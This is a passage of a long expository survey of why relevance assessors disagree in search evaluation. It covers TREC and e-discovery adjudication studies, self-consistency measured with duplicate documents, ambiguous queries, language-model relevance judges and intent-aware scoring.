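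The analogy doesn't show that documents are like T's. Grossman and Cormack used the game only as an illustration. To argue that most disputed legal documents had a clear answer, they relied on a separate re-examination of such documents. A ruler can settle an argument about a T, but the nearest equivalent for a document is a senior lawyer's decision, and another senior lawyer may decide differently.

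### Predicting where people disagree

Another approach is to examine which documents assessors disagree about. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* relates disagreement to the ranks that search systems gave each document in TREC-4, the collection that Voorhees studied. If one assessor had judged a document relevant, a second almost always agreed when the systems ranked it high, but was about as likely to reject it as accept it when they ranked it low. The strength of this relationship varied widely between topics.

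Any of the three causes could produce the same pattern. A document that fits only an unusual reading of the query tends to rank low, and assessors who read the query in the usual way will reject it. A document accepted by mistake is also likely to rank low, because most irrelevant documents do. A document that only somebody with unusual standards would find useful is likely to rank low too. The paper acknowledges that the shares of disagreement due to inattention, different conceptions of relevance and different thresholds are unknown.

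Features of the text predict disagreement less well than the systems' rankings do. In *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement*, Chandar, Webber and Carterette sorted documents by how likely three assessors were predicted to disagree about them, then scored the order by mean average precision, counting disputed documents as relevant. A random order would score 0.216. Reading level scored 0.239, the diffuseness of the vocabulary 0.261, and the systems' rankings 0.372. Combining all the predictors scored 0.362, slightly worse than the rankings alone.

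Chandar and colleagues found more disagreement about texts that scored as easy to read, although they had expected more about difficult ones. They doubted that ease was the reason. Many of the easy texts they examined were transcripts of debates, speeches and interviews, which have short sentences but shift between subjects.

Even if the disagreement does come from the transcripts, that doesn't explain why assessors disagree. They may miss a relevant remark in a long debate, or may not know what a speaker is referring to. They may also see the remark and disagree about whether a passing mention is enough. An experiment could help to distinguish these causes. If assessors disagreed much less when they had unlimited time to read the transcripts, haste would be a likely cause. If they disagreed just as much until somebody supplied the missing context, ambiguity would be likelier.

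## How much disagreement is plain error?

To count errors, researchers must arrange the careful second look that would lead an assessor to withdraw a label. In adjudication, someone with more authority re-examines disputed labels. In repetition, the same assessor judges a document again, ideally without remembering the first label. Both methods have exposed many plain mistakes. Results from repetition also suggest that momentary slips cause only a minority of the disagreement between assessors.

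### Appealing to a senior lawyer

TREC's Legal track simulated e-discovery. For 2009 its organisers took email from the collapsed energy company Enron and invented a securities fraud lawsuit with seven requests for documents. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, describe how each document in a sample got its final label:

1. A senior lawyer, known as the Topic Authority, decided what counted as relevant to a request. Teams with search systems could question the lawyer for up to ten hours before they submitted their results.
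2. Law students and professional reviewers, working from written guidelines, went through 49,285 documents and gave them first-pass labels.
3. The teams saw these labels and could appeal against any they thought wrong, giving their grounds in writing.
4. The lawyer ruled on each appeal, and the ruling became the final label.

Grossman and Cormack count 2,976 appeals by teams, covering 6.0 percent of the documents. The lawyers granted 2,652 of the appeals, overturning 89 percent of the disputed labels and changing the labels of 5.4 percent of the documents.

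Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, point out that these corrections raised the best teams' estimated recall (the share of relevant documents they found) from under 20 percent to about 80 percent on four requests. They argue that competent reviewers could have produced the low initial estimates, because the sample represented more than 700,000 irrelevant documents. Wrongly marking one in 200 of those as relevant would add 3,500 false entries to the answer key, enough on some requests to halve the measured recall of a perfect system.

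### Clear mistakes and arguable documents

Grossman and Cormack wanted to know whether the overturned labels were mistakes or reasonable opinions. They grouped the reversals by request and direction of change, then drew 50 at random from each group, or took all if there were fewer. One of the two read each of the roughly 620 documents alongside the request and the guidelines, and coded it as clearly relevant, clearly irrelevant or arguable. "Arguable" meant that informed, reasonable people might disagree.

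Many of the mistakes were simple. One request was for documents about the destruction of evidence, and a reviewer accepted an email that used the phrase "rip it to shreds" figuratively. Another was for documents about gambling on football, and a reviewer accepted an email whose subject line showed it was about baseball, although the guidelines excluded other sports.

An email about deleting spare copies of some credit approval lists was arguable because neither the request nor the guidelines specified whether deleting duplicates counts as destruction. A whimsical remark about football on television was also arguable. The guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they referred to a particular player, team or game, and readers could disagree about whether that exclusion applied. The lawyers could have settled both cases with another line of guidance, so the disagreements look more like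 ambiguity than perspective.

| Lawyer's change | Lawyer clearly right | Arguable | Lawyer clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From irrelevant to relevant | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| From relevant to irrelevant | 89% | 3% | 8% |

About 5 percent of the sampled reversals were arguable. The sampling gave small groups as much weight as large ones. Weighting each group by its number of reversals changes the results little, with about 4 percent arguable and the lawyer wrong in about 8 percent. Grossman and Cormack, like many others at the TREC workshop, had expected most of the disputed documents to be borderline.

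### How far the result reaches

Both authors acknowledge that they were not neutral judges of these rulings. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for the request about destroying evidence. According to Hedin and colleagues, Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo had appealed 1,492 labels on four other requests and won 1,336 times, which is half of all the reversals. So for a large part of the sample, one of the two had made the ruling or belonged to the team that asked for it. The lawyers who ruled had also read the team's argument for changing the label but heard nothing from the reviewer who had assigned it.

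Grossman also reconsidered ten of her own rulings, in random order and without seeing the earlier labels. Cormack had coded nine of these documents as arguable and thought her ruling on the tenth clearly wrong. She repeated her ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. These were the most doubtful cases in a sample of 100, so her results on them don't measure her general reliability. The "arguable" category was unsteady, since Grossman found only one of Cormack's nine arguable documents arguable and the other eight clear. She did not reconsider the 90 rulings that he had thought clearly right, and she might have found some of those arguable.

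The written guidelines also limit the result, because they had probably removed much of the ambiguity before the reviewers started. The guidelines for the request about destroying evidence ran to five pages, and Grossman wrote them after dozens of hours of discussion with teams. The same document can be clearly irrelevant under a rule about football jokes but arguable under a one-line request. Grossman and Cormack therefore restrict their conclusion to requests and guidelines like these.

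It is unclear, however, how much the guidelines helped. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, had two high-school students judge documents for the same request, some with only its one-sentence text and some with all five pages of guidelines. Kappa between the students was 0.52 with the short text and 0.53 with the guidelines. With the guidelines, agreement with the final labels rose for one student and fell for the other, but neither change was statistically significant. The guidelines may have left more ambiguity than their length suggests, or the students may have been unable to remember five pages of rules.

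The appeals also covered only some of the disagreements. Hedin and colleagues list 21,048 conflicts between a team and a first-pass reviewer, and teams appealed 3,795 of them. (Both totals count a document more than once if several teams disputed its label.) Grossman and Cormack assume that teams mostly agreed with the labels they left alone, but a team may also have let a label stand because the case looked too arguable to win or because it didn't want to do the work. Five of the 24 submissions led to no appeals, and these account for nearly half of the conflicts. On one request, Hedin and colleagues thought it very likely that many errors remained because the teams had appealed so little. The 5 percent figure therefore describes only disputes that a team chose to bring and won, and clear mistakes are probably overrepresented among these.

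Inattention does not explain all the overturned labels. Wang (2011), in *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, had four law students and four library science students judge documents from the Legal track. For two requests, lawyers had overturned the first-pass labels of half the documents. If the first reviewers had made random mistakes, new readers should have found these documents no harder than the rest. But all eight students matched the final labels less often on the overturned documents, and they also agreed less with each other. On a request about financial forecasts, kappa between pairs of students ranged from −0.02 to 0.47 for the overturned documents and from 0.26 to 0.77 for the others. Something about the overturned documents was misleading reviewers, though a hard document can still have a right answer, as the T-shaped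 figures in Grossman and Cormack's game did.

### When one lawyer's view is the standard

Some of these doubts disappear if the senior lawyer is right by definition, a position Webber sets out. In a real lawsuit, a senior lawyer supervises the review and certifies to the court that the client has handed over what it should. Junior reviewers work on that lawyer's behalf, so if they depart from the lawyer's idea of relevance, they hand over the wrong documents, however good their reasons. Webber therefore counts disagreement with the Topic Authority as error.

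This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, similar to letting the person who made a request judge the results. It also gives reviewers a definite standard, and many of them fell far short of it. In reflections published by the TREC Legal Track, the seven Topic Authorities reported "many flagrant errors" in the first-pass labels.

But Webber's rule counts a label as an error whatever caused it. Hedin and colleagues describe a reviewer who marked 64 percent of one batch relevant, when the average for other batches on the same request was 9 percent. Some of the accepted documents were about football, the subject of a different request. The organisers suspected that this reviewer had been judging documents against all seven requests at once. If so, the reviewer could have reread every document and kept every label, because the mistake was about which request to apply. Webber's rule counts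 these labels as the same kind of error as a label given because the reviewer missed a paragraph, or one from a reviewer who understood the guidelines and had a good argument for reading the request more broadly.

The standard for relevance can also change during a review. The Topic Authorities reported that their views of relevance became more refined over time, and that some appeals relied on cruder rules than those they had since given other teams. According to Hedin and colleagues, a Topic Authority could also consider legal strategy and tactics. A reviewer who misreads nothing and keeps applying the same rules might therefore match the Topic Authority's view one week and be in error the next.

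The adjudication did not include the most direct test of error, which is to return the documents to the first-pass reviewers and ask whether they stand by their labels. We can safely guess what the reviewer of the baseball email would have said, but not what a reviewer would have said about a document that is merely hard to judge.

### The arithmetic of slips

Repetition needs no higher authority. Suppose an assessor has a settled view of every document but enters the opposite label with probability e. She judges the same document twice, and a slip the first time makes a slip the second time neither more nor less likely. Her labels contradict each other when exactly one of them is a slip, so the contradiction rate s is

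s = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

If she slips on one document in ten, s is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The error rate is roughly half the contradiction rate because either label could be the wrong one. On another 1 percent of documents she slips both times and agrees with herself on the wrong answer. To work backwards from an observed contradiction rate, solve for e:

e = (1 − √(1 − 2s)) / 2

The formula assumes that she is as likely to reject a relevant document as to accept an irrelevant one. But the first-pass legal reviewers rejected about 22 percent of the relevant documents and accepted about 4 percent of the irrelevant ones, measured against the final labels.

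It also assumes that every document is equally easy to get wrong. An assessor who never slips on 64 documents out of 100, but in effect tosses a coin for the other 36, will also contradict herself on 18, just like the assessor with a 10 percent error rate. But she has no settled view of those 36 documents for her labels to misreport, so it makes little sense to call half of her coin tosses errors.

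### Duplicates in the pool

TREC has unintentionally run this experiment many times, because its pools contain near-identical documents, such as mirrored web pages and news stories that an agency sent out twice, and the same assessor usually judges both copies. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson used text similarity to find such pairs in eight years of TREC collections. They checked samples by hand and found that only about 3 percent of the pairs were not duplicates.

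Assessors gave the two copies contradictory labels in 15 to 19 percent of pairs, depending on the collection. With three grades instead of two, the figure reached 24 percent in one web collection. In the two web collections, about a quarter of the topics tested had more contradictions than chance would explain. On those topics, assessors contradicted themselves on 36 to 79 percent of pairs.

Putting 0.19 into the formula gives an error rate of about 11 percent, but that is much too high. Scholer and colleagues counted only pairs in which the assessor had called at least one copy relevant, which leaves out the pairs in which she rejected both, the majority in most pools. Suppose 20 percent of the pairs are truly relevant and the assessor misjudges only 2 percent of documents. She then contradicts herself on 3.9 percent of all pairs and accepts both copies in 19.2 percent. Among the pairs Scholer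 and colleagues would count, the contradiction rate is 3.9 / (3.9 + 19.2), or 17 percent, so a 2 percent error rate is enough to produce the kind of figure they observed.

Counting this way makes the results comparable with overlap. An assessor who contradicts herself on 15 to 19 percent of such pairs has an overlap with herself of 0.81 to 0.85, whereas the overlap between different assessors in Voorhees's experiment was only 0.42 to 0.49. If independent slips were the only source of disagreement, two people would contradict each other no more often than one person contradicts herself. Most of the gap must come from different readings, different standards or mistakes that one person makes every time.

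### Memory and drift

An assessor sees both copies of a document during the same job, so she may recognise the second and repeat her earlier label. Her errors on the two copies are then not independent. If she remembered and repeated every label, she would never contradict herself, however many mistakes she made. Error rates estimated from duplicates therefore tend to be too low.

Assessors contradicted themselves more often when copies were farther apart in the judging order. In the TREC-6 collection, copies that received the same label were an average of 32 documents apart, while those that received different labels were 133 apart. Scholer and colleagues also examined a second set of TREC-6 labels from assessors who ran their own searches and judged the ranked results, where copies tend to appear close together. Those assessors contradicted themselves on 8 percent of pairs, compared with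 16 percent for the official labels.

In *Relatively Relevant*, Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010) interpret the effect of distance as drift, meaning that an assessor's idea of relevance changes as she works through the pool. They reason that random slips would be equally common in near and distant pairs. But this holds only if assessors don't remember their earlier labels. An assessor with fixed standards who occasionally slipped and gradually forgot her labels would produce the same pattern.

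Scholer and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on memory. They divided the relevant documents for each topic of a web collection into those judged early and those judged late, and used each half to rank 60 search systems. Tau between the two rankings was 0.49, compared with an average of 0.75 for random halves. But assessors had seen the documents in roughly the order a program collected them from the web, with most ordinary web pages first and many PDF files at the end, so the two halves differed in content as well as timing. When they repeated the test with web pages only, tau was 0.61, still lower than in any of 1,000 random splits. In another year's web collection, the difference from random splits was not significant. Drift probably occurs, but these tests don't show how much of the inconsistency it causes.

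When an assessor would change a label because her standard has moved, the cause is a changed understanding of the task rather than a slip. A full definition at the start might have kept her standard in place. The grades suggest that many contradictions were of this borderline kind. In the two web collections with three grades, 72 and 82 percent of the contradictions were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant". Only about 7 percent were between "not relevant" and "highly relevant", where a misread document or a wrong click is more likely.

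### An archivist and his own emails

A long gap between judgments makes reviewers less likely to remember their earlier decisions. Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had reviewed 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration as part of his job. He decided whether each was subject to a legal hold after the mass shooting at Virginia Tech, whether it was an archival record, and whether the public could see it. At least two years later, Cormack and Grossman had him judge 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions. They chose many emails that were likely to be in dispute, then weighted the results to estimate his consistency over the whole collection.

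| Decision | Overlap with himself | Share of emails with contradictory labels |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to legal hold | 0.81 | about 1% |
| Archival record | 0.60 | about 21% |
| Restricted record | 0.64 | about 8% |

Christman was an experienced professional applying his own standards, and no one had more authority over these decisions. Yet his repeated judgments on archival records overlapped not much more than those of some pairs of TREC assessors. If all his contradictions were independent, symmetric slips, his error rate on that decision would have been about 12 percent.

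Two months after the second review, he judged all 901 disputed emails a third time, again blind. He agreed sometimes with his first decision and sometimes with his second, and leaned towards the negative answer. Cormack and Grossman suggest that he may have been more diligent by then, or better informed after seeing many borderline cases. He volunteered that "this was a challenging review", which they take as a sign that the disputed emails were hard to classify and not just misfiled at random.

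A fourth review could test whether he contradicted himself about archival records by mistake or because he was undecided. If by mistake, his third and fourth labels for the disputed emails should match about 79 percent of the time, as his labels for the whole collection did. If he was undecided, the labels should match only about half the time.

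## How much disagreement comes from an unclear request?

If momentary slips cause only a minority of the disagreement between assessors, unclear requests may well explain much of the rest. The usual remedy is to write down what the searcher wants. In experiments, this has raised agreement less than one might expect, and some attempts to be more precise have lowered it. One reason is that other parts of the task can be unclear even when the request is clear.

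### Four places where ambiguity enters

A query may fit more than one need. In the study by Parry and colleagues, two assessors imagined different searchers behind the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy". Agreement among these two and the original NIST assessor was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more assessors) of 0.06. Knowing who was asking would settle which reading was right.

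Label definitions can leave room for disagreement even when assessors imagine the same need. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", both new assessors thought the searcher wanted to know how far Charles de Gaulle airport is from the city. Both reserved grade 3 for a concise distance or travel time and gave a 2 to any other passage that mentioned either. They disagreed about grade 1, "related". One required some detail about travel, such as its cost, and so rejected most of the pool. The other accepted passages that said only that the airport is near Paris. Kappa was 0.08, almost as low as for the dysarthria query. Worked examples of grade 1 might have prevented much of this disagreement, and it disappears if researchers count only grades 2 and 3 as relevant.

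Documents can lack context that an assessor needs. Parry and colleagues examined nine passages that NIST's assessor had graded 0 and a new assessor graded 3. These included the passages about goldfish that never name the fish. An assessor could guess the subject because a search system had retrieved the passage for a query about goldfish. But some assessors noted that they thought such a passage was relevant and still graded it irrelevant, because it did not make sense by itself. Seeing the title of the original page might settle this, but a fuller account of the searcher's need would not.

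The instructions may leave open how strictly to apply a request. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) had people at the University of Sheffield judge web pages for their own searches and for one another's (*A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*). For a task about the release dates of two films, one participant accepted a page that did not give the dates, because it seemed useful to the searcher anyway. Others did not know whether to mark down blogs and opinion pieces. Even people judging pages for their own searches wondered whether to follow what they had written or what they had really wanted.

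Language models are sensitive to instructions too. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), GPT-4 judged 3,000 documents from TREC's 2004 Robust collection under 42 rewordings of the same instructions. Its agreement with TREC's assessors ranged from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.72, and it was not apparent from the wordings which would do well. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues gave models roles such as subject expert or evidence checker. The roles mostly changed how strict the models were, how much evidence they required or which interpretation they emphasised.

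### Three queries with fixed narratives

Parry and colleagues tried to isolate the disagreement that comes from the query. They chose three queries on which assessors had shown low, median and high agreement, and fixed two narratives for each. Half the assessors judged the passages under one narrative and half under the other. The table shows how kappa changed from query to query.

| Comparison | Narrative 1 | Narrative 2 | Overall |
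|---|---|---|---|
| From the low-agreement query to the median one | +24% | +46% | +79% |
| From the median query to the high-agreement one | −8% | +19% | +1% |

They concluded that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity. They also proposed that ambiguity in the query's wording contributes most to disagreement, whichever narrative assessors use.

These percentages can't show the effect of a narrative, because they compare one query with another and assessors had a narrative for all three. Measuring the effect would require two sets of labels for the same query, one from assessors with a narrative and one from similar assessors without it. Even then, a query chosen for its very low agreement would probably show higher agreement when relabeled, by chance alone. Percentage changes also hide the level of agreement, since a rise of 79 percent could take kappa from 0.10 to 0.18 or from 0.40 to 0.72.

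The results also fit the larger claim poorly. If different readings of the query had caused the low agreement, giving everyone in a group the same reading should have removed it. Yet within both groups, agreement was still lowest on the query where it had been lowest before. Parry and colleagues raise the possibility that assessors interpreted the narrative itself differently. The subject may also have been harder, the passages may have lacked context, or the assessors may have had different standards. With one query at each level, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Parry and colleagues rate the intent of the three queries as difficult, median and easy to work out, but they had picked the queries by agreement, so they are assuming that unclear intent caused the disagreement.

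A strict narrative can also lower kappa without causing many disputes. Suppose two assessors each accept three passages out of 100, with only one in common. They agree on 96 passages, but kappa is 0.31. If they each accepted 50, with 48 in common, they would also agree on 96, but kappa would be 0.92.

The overall rise in agreement, 79 percent, is larger than the rise within either group. If the overall figure averages all pairs of assessors, then agreement between people with different narratives must have risen by even more than 79 percent. Working from different narratives, relative to sharing one, therefore reduced agreement more on the low-agreement query than on the median one. This is evidence that the choice of reading matters a great deal for some queries, but it is not enough to rank the query's wording above every other cause of disagreement.

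### More detail for human assessors

Wakeling and colleagues collected unusually complete requests. Each of their 20 participants described one closed search, which had a single definite answer, and one open search, which would need several sources. They wrote a one-sentence request, described the situation behind it, and explained what would make a page relevant or irrelevant, using about 86 words in all. For 16 of these searches, five other people judged the same 15 pages as the searcher.

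The six assessors agreed more on closed searches (Fleiss' kappa 0.59) than on open ones (0.48), and their overall kappa was 0.55. Overlap between the searchers and the outsiders was 0.61. This is higher than Voorhees found, but nearly half of these pages were relevant, which makes high overlap easier to reach.

These requests still left plenty of disagreement. The outsiders agreed no better with one another than with the searcher, as kappa was 0.53 without the searcher and 0.55 with her. This suggests that the outsiders were not all guessing wrong in the same way about something only the searcher knew. They may instead have filled the gaps in different ways, especially in open searches. On a seven-point scale, their confidence averaged 6.9 for a search about the year the original Vienna State Opera House was completed, but 4.6 for one about what led to the 2008 recession, even though the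 searcher in that case was completely confident.

Longer descriptions did not lead assessors to accept more or fewer pages. *Studying Relevance Judging Behavior of Secondary Assessors*, in which people thought aloud as they judged, had given preliminary evidence that the amount of detail does influence judgments. The two results are compatible because the Sheffield descriptions were all fairly long, so they can't show how the outsiders would have judged with only a query.

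Descriptions of what the searcher is looking for may help most when assessors lack background knowledge. In *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (2008), generalists disagreed about the meaning of specialist queries significantly more often than experts did, and often relied on matching keywords. The generalists became more accurate when experts gave them such descriptions.

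Detailed guidelines can also make assessors agree less with the person who wrote them. Before the experiment in which five pages of legal guidelines made no clear difference, Webber ran a trial with the same two high-school students on a different request. They judged about 80 documents in each of three conditions.

| Kappa | Short request | Detailed guidelines | After consulting each other |
|---|---|---|---|
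| Between the students | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| First student and official labels | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Second student and official labels | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

None of these changes was statistically significant, though the first student's drop from 0.56 to 0.22 came close. If the pattern is real, the students were settling on a shared interpretation that differed from the official one.

At the end of the main experiment, the students reviewed documents together, and kappa between them rose to at least 0.95. One student's agreement with the official labels also rose significantly, but Webber suspected that this student had been drawn towards the other's view. He also cited a 2002 project by Sormunen in which six master's students corrected a set of trial judgments and met regularly over six months. Their kappa was 0.69, compared with 0.45 to 0.51 for Voorhees's assessors. Discussion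 can raise kappa by clearing up ambiguity, but also by persuading people to drop a reasonable view.

More detailed labels have had mixed effects. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts rated answers to clinical questions under a coarse scheme and a fine-grained one. Their agreement (kappa) on correctness was higher under the fine-grained scheme, at about 0.9 compared with 0.74, but their agreement on relevance was lower, at about 0.3 compared with 0.71. In *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020), students' kappa with the majority label was 0.5 to 0.8 with two relevance classes and 0.3 to 0.6 with four. The extra boundaries may matter less for correctness than for relevance because assessors can often check whether an answer is factually correct.

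### Fuller requests for language-model judges

Developers often give a language-model judge only the query. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judge agrees more with people when it gets a full topic, with a description and a narrative. TREC's Deep Learning collections have no such topics, so a language model wrote them, either from the query alone or from the query and a few documents that human assessors had already labelled. For comparison, the study also used the 2004 Robust collection, which has topics written by people. The table gives kappa between TREC's assessors and one of the judges, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

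| What the judge received | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | Robust 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original request (a bare query for Deep Learning, a full topic for Robust) | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| A topic that a model wrote from the query | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| A topic that a model wrote from the query, one relevant document and one irrelevant document | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

A model that sees only the query has to guess what the assessor wanted. On the 2019 collection, judging by that guess lowered kappa, although it also brought the model's grades closer to NIST's, reducing the average distance from 0.67 to 0.58. Labelled examples show how the assessor read the query, and they raised kappa above its level with the query alone. They also show how strict she was, so the gain may not come entirely from a clearer query. In 2012, Webber speculated that people may convey an idea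 of relevance better to an algorithm through examples than to another person through instructions.

On the Robust collection, replacing the real topic with a guessed one cut kappa from 0.56 to 0.31. The real topics evidently contained useful information, but some of the loss probably came from misleading guesses. The judge gave the top grade to 3 percent of documents under the guessed topics and 24 percent under the real ones. Leaving a narrative out seems to do less harm than inventing one. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* used the same 3,000 documents and found that adding the real narrative to GPT-4's prompt raised kappa by only 0.06 on average, and adding the description raised it by 0.01.

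Adding a description and narrative to the query also made the models agree more with one another. On the 2019 collection, four models that saw only the query had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39 and called 71 percent of passages relevant. With the additions, kappa was 0.43 and the share fell to 60 percent, still well above the 44 percent that people called relevant. Keller and colleagues treat higher agreement as a sign of more reliable evaluation. But judges can also agree because they have all received the same guess about what the searcher wanted, even if that guess is wrong.

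*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) divided relevance into explicit criteria to make its meaning clearer. The model's grade still differed from the human grade by at least two steps for 1,009 of 4,412 query-document pairs. In 92 percent of those cases, the model was too lenient.

### Scoring a ranking under each reading

When a query comes from a log, nobody can supply the real narrative, and different readings may be right for different searchers. Intent-aware evaluation keeps those readings apart. Assessors judge the documents under each reading, and researchers score the ranking separately with each set of labels. They then average the scores, weighting each one by the probability of its reading:

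S = Σ P(i) × S(i)

P(i) is the share of searchers who mean reading i, and S(i) is the ranking's score under that reading.

Suppose that 70 percent of people who search for "dog day afternoon meaning" mean the film and 30 percent mean the phrase, and that each passage helps only one group. The measure is reciprocal rank, which suits searchers who need only one good result.

| First result, second result | Score if the film is meant | Score if the phrase is meant | Weighted score |
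|---|---|---|---|
| Film, film | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Film, phrase | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Phrase, film | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Phrase, phrase | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The best list scores (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85. A single assessor who assumed the searcher meant the film would score the first two lists equally. An assessor who assumed the searcher meant the phrase would prefer either of the last two. The weighted score is highest for the list that puts the more common reading first and still serves the other searchers.

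The choice of measure also matters. If each reading has two good passages, nDCG over two results gives 0.70 to the list with two film passages and 0.55 to the list with one of each, because a second film passage counts as a further gain. Counting it this way is appropriate if searchers want several explanations, but not if one is enough.

Errors in the probabilities can also change the result. If only 40 percent of searchers meant the film, the list with the phrase first and the film second would have a reciprocal-rank score of 0.80, and the reverse order would score 0.70.

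*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) scores answers to ambiguous questions in two simpler ways. The first checks the answer against one reading picked at random. Over many trials, this gives the same average as weighting each reading by its chance of being picked. The second accepts an answer that is correct under at least one reading, which gives an upper bound that ignores ambiguity. All four lists in the example would score 1 under this second method.

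Real questions often have more than two readings. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) uses 575 ambiguous questions with about 4.3 readings each, so judging the same documents under every reading would take more than four times as many labels. Language models could reduce the amount of human labeling. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model one reading of a question and has it score, from 0 to 10, how fully an answer addresses that reading.

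Separate labels for each reading would also help measure how much disagreement the query causes. If two assessors each independently choose one reading 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent of the time, they will choose different readings 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42), and so disagree that often about a passage that suits only one reading, even if neither makes a mistake. Any disagreement that remains when both judge under the same reading must have another cause.

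## How can a genuine difference of view be recognised?

Even when the request is clear and slips have been corrected, assessors may disagree because of a difference in perspective or for other reasons, such as a misunderstanding that one of them never noticed. Researchers therefore can't identify perspective by elimination alone and also need positive signs that an assessor holds a considered view.

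In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers judge the relevance of web pages and copy two or three sentences to support each label. For the request "How do you identify a Norway Spruce?", one worker copied a passage that gives the tree's size and describes its shoots as orange-brown and hairless, then called the page "probably not relevant". Three others copied the same sentences and called the page relevant. All four had noticed the passage, so they seem to have disagreed about whether it was enough to identify a tree.

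Four signs would strengthen the case that the first worker had a view of her own.

- Stability: she gives the page the same label again after she has had time to forget it.
- Coherence: she applies the same standard to other pages, for example by rejecting any that don't say how the tree differs from other conifers.
- Reasons: she can say what the page lacks and why the searcher would need it.
- Survival: she keeps her label after learning who is asking and what the grades mean.

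### How each sign can mislead

An assessor can give the same label consistently because she holds the same misconception each time. For example, "Norway pine" is another name for the red pine, but an assessor may think it means the Norway spruce. She will accept pages about Norway pine as relevant to Norway spruce today and again next year, but would withdraw those labels if she learned that the two are different trees.

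Consistent labels can come from an unclear request. For a topic on folk remedies for a sore throat, NIST's assessor seems to have rejected anything described as a home remedy, a herbal remedy or even grandma's remedy. This rule is consistent, but Kutlu and colleagues attributed seven of their eight disagreements with this assessor to the topic, which doesn't define "folk remedy".

People can also give sensible reasons for answering the wrong question. Another topic asked for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association. Kutlu and colleagues examined 80 crowd judgments for this topic and found that the worker had misunderstood it in 46 of them. These workers usually copied out a description of the disease, which would have been good support if the searcher had wanted to know about the illness.

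Finally, a disagreement may persist because the clarification had no effect. Under the track's instructions, assessors were to reject pages that only link to an answer. A NIST assessor still accepted a page that only linked to the lyrics of "Feliz Navidad". The assessor may have disagreed with the rule or forgotten it.

The signs are more useful together, especially if researchers use an assessor's stated reason to predict her labels on new pages. If the strict worker says that a page must give a feature that sets the spruce apart from other conifers, she should accept a two-line page about its unusually long, hanging cones and reject a long page about its height and timber. If she had been judging pages by their length, she would do the opposite. But a worker who was confused about the pine would also pass this test, so somebody has to check the reason against the facts.

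### Reasons from the crowd

Kutlu and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments on 5,000 pages from TREC's 2014 Web track, with five workers per page. The majority label matched NIST's on 80 percent of the pages. They then sampled 200 of the remaining pages, including some from each level of disagreement. Two of the researchers judged these pages without seeing the existing labels, agreed on an answer, and then chose the most likely cause for each label that differed from theirs. When they saw clear evidence against a label, they generally attributed it to human error. If the label seemed reasonable under another interpretation of the topic or another standard of relevance, they looked for the cause in that difference.

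| Authors' verdict | NIST's 200 judgments | Crowd's 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the label | 51.5% | 51.2% |
| Human error | 21.5% | 36.7% |
| Different perception of relevance | 20% | 5.6% |
| Unclear topic or technical problem | 7% | about 6% |

"Different perception of relevance" is the category closest to perspective, but it is broader. About a third of NIST's share, or 7 percent of all its judgments, consists of pages that the instructions excluded, like the one with the link to the lyrics. The other 13 percent are differences over how much relevant content a page needs. For example, NIST's assessor rejected a page with only the first four lines of the theme song from *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, but the authors thought four lines were enough.

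NIST's assessors gave no reasons, so the authors had to infer them from the labels. For example, the assessor may have wanted the whole song or may have overlooked the four lines. Having to infer reasons could partly explain why differences in perception make up a larger share of NIST's judgments than of the crowd's. A crowd worker's excerpt could expose a misreading, but when the authors had only a label, they could suppose there was a good reason for it. Trained assessors may also make fewer crude mistakes, which would leave differences in standards as a larger share of their disputed labels.

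The excerpts also exposed faulty agreement. About 27 percent of the crowd labels that the authors thought correct appeared to be right by accident. For example, some workers had supported the right label with sentences from a different page. Excerpts were much less helpful when a worker judged a page irrelevant, because a worker can't copy out what a page lacks. An assessor who rejects a page has to explain the decision in her own words.

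### Certain but divided

Confidence may seem to be another sign of a considered view. *Studying Relevance Judging Behavior of Secondary Assessors* describes an experiment in which 48 people judged documents for TREC topics such as black bear attacks and railway accidents, and said how certain they were. The hope was that assessors would feel uncertain about the documents on which people tend to disagree, and that their uncertainty could then be used to choose documents for another assessor to check.

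The participants were almost as certain about documents that had divided earlier assessors as about the others. On documents with high consensus, their judgments matched NIST's labels more often when they were certain. On the divisive documents, few judgments matched NIST's labels, whether or not the participant was certain.

The low match rate does not by itself show that people were making mistakes. If a document splits assessors evenly, half of them will disagree with the official label, whichever it is. Participants' certainty made no difference to how often they matched NIST, which is more informative. If the uncertain participants had been guessing and the certain ones had seen decisive evidence, the certain ones should have matched more often.

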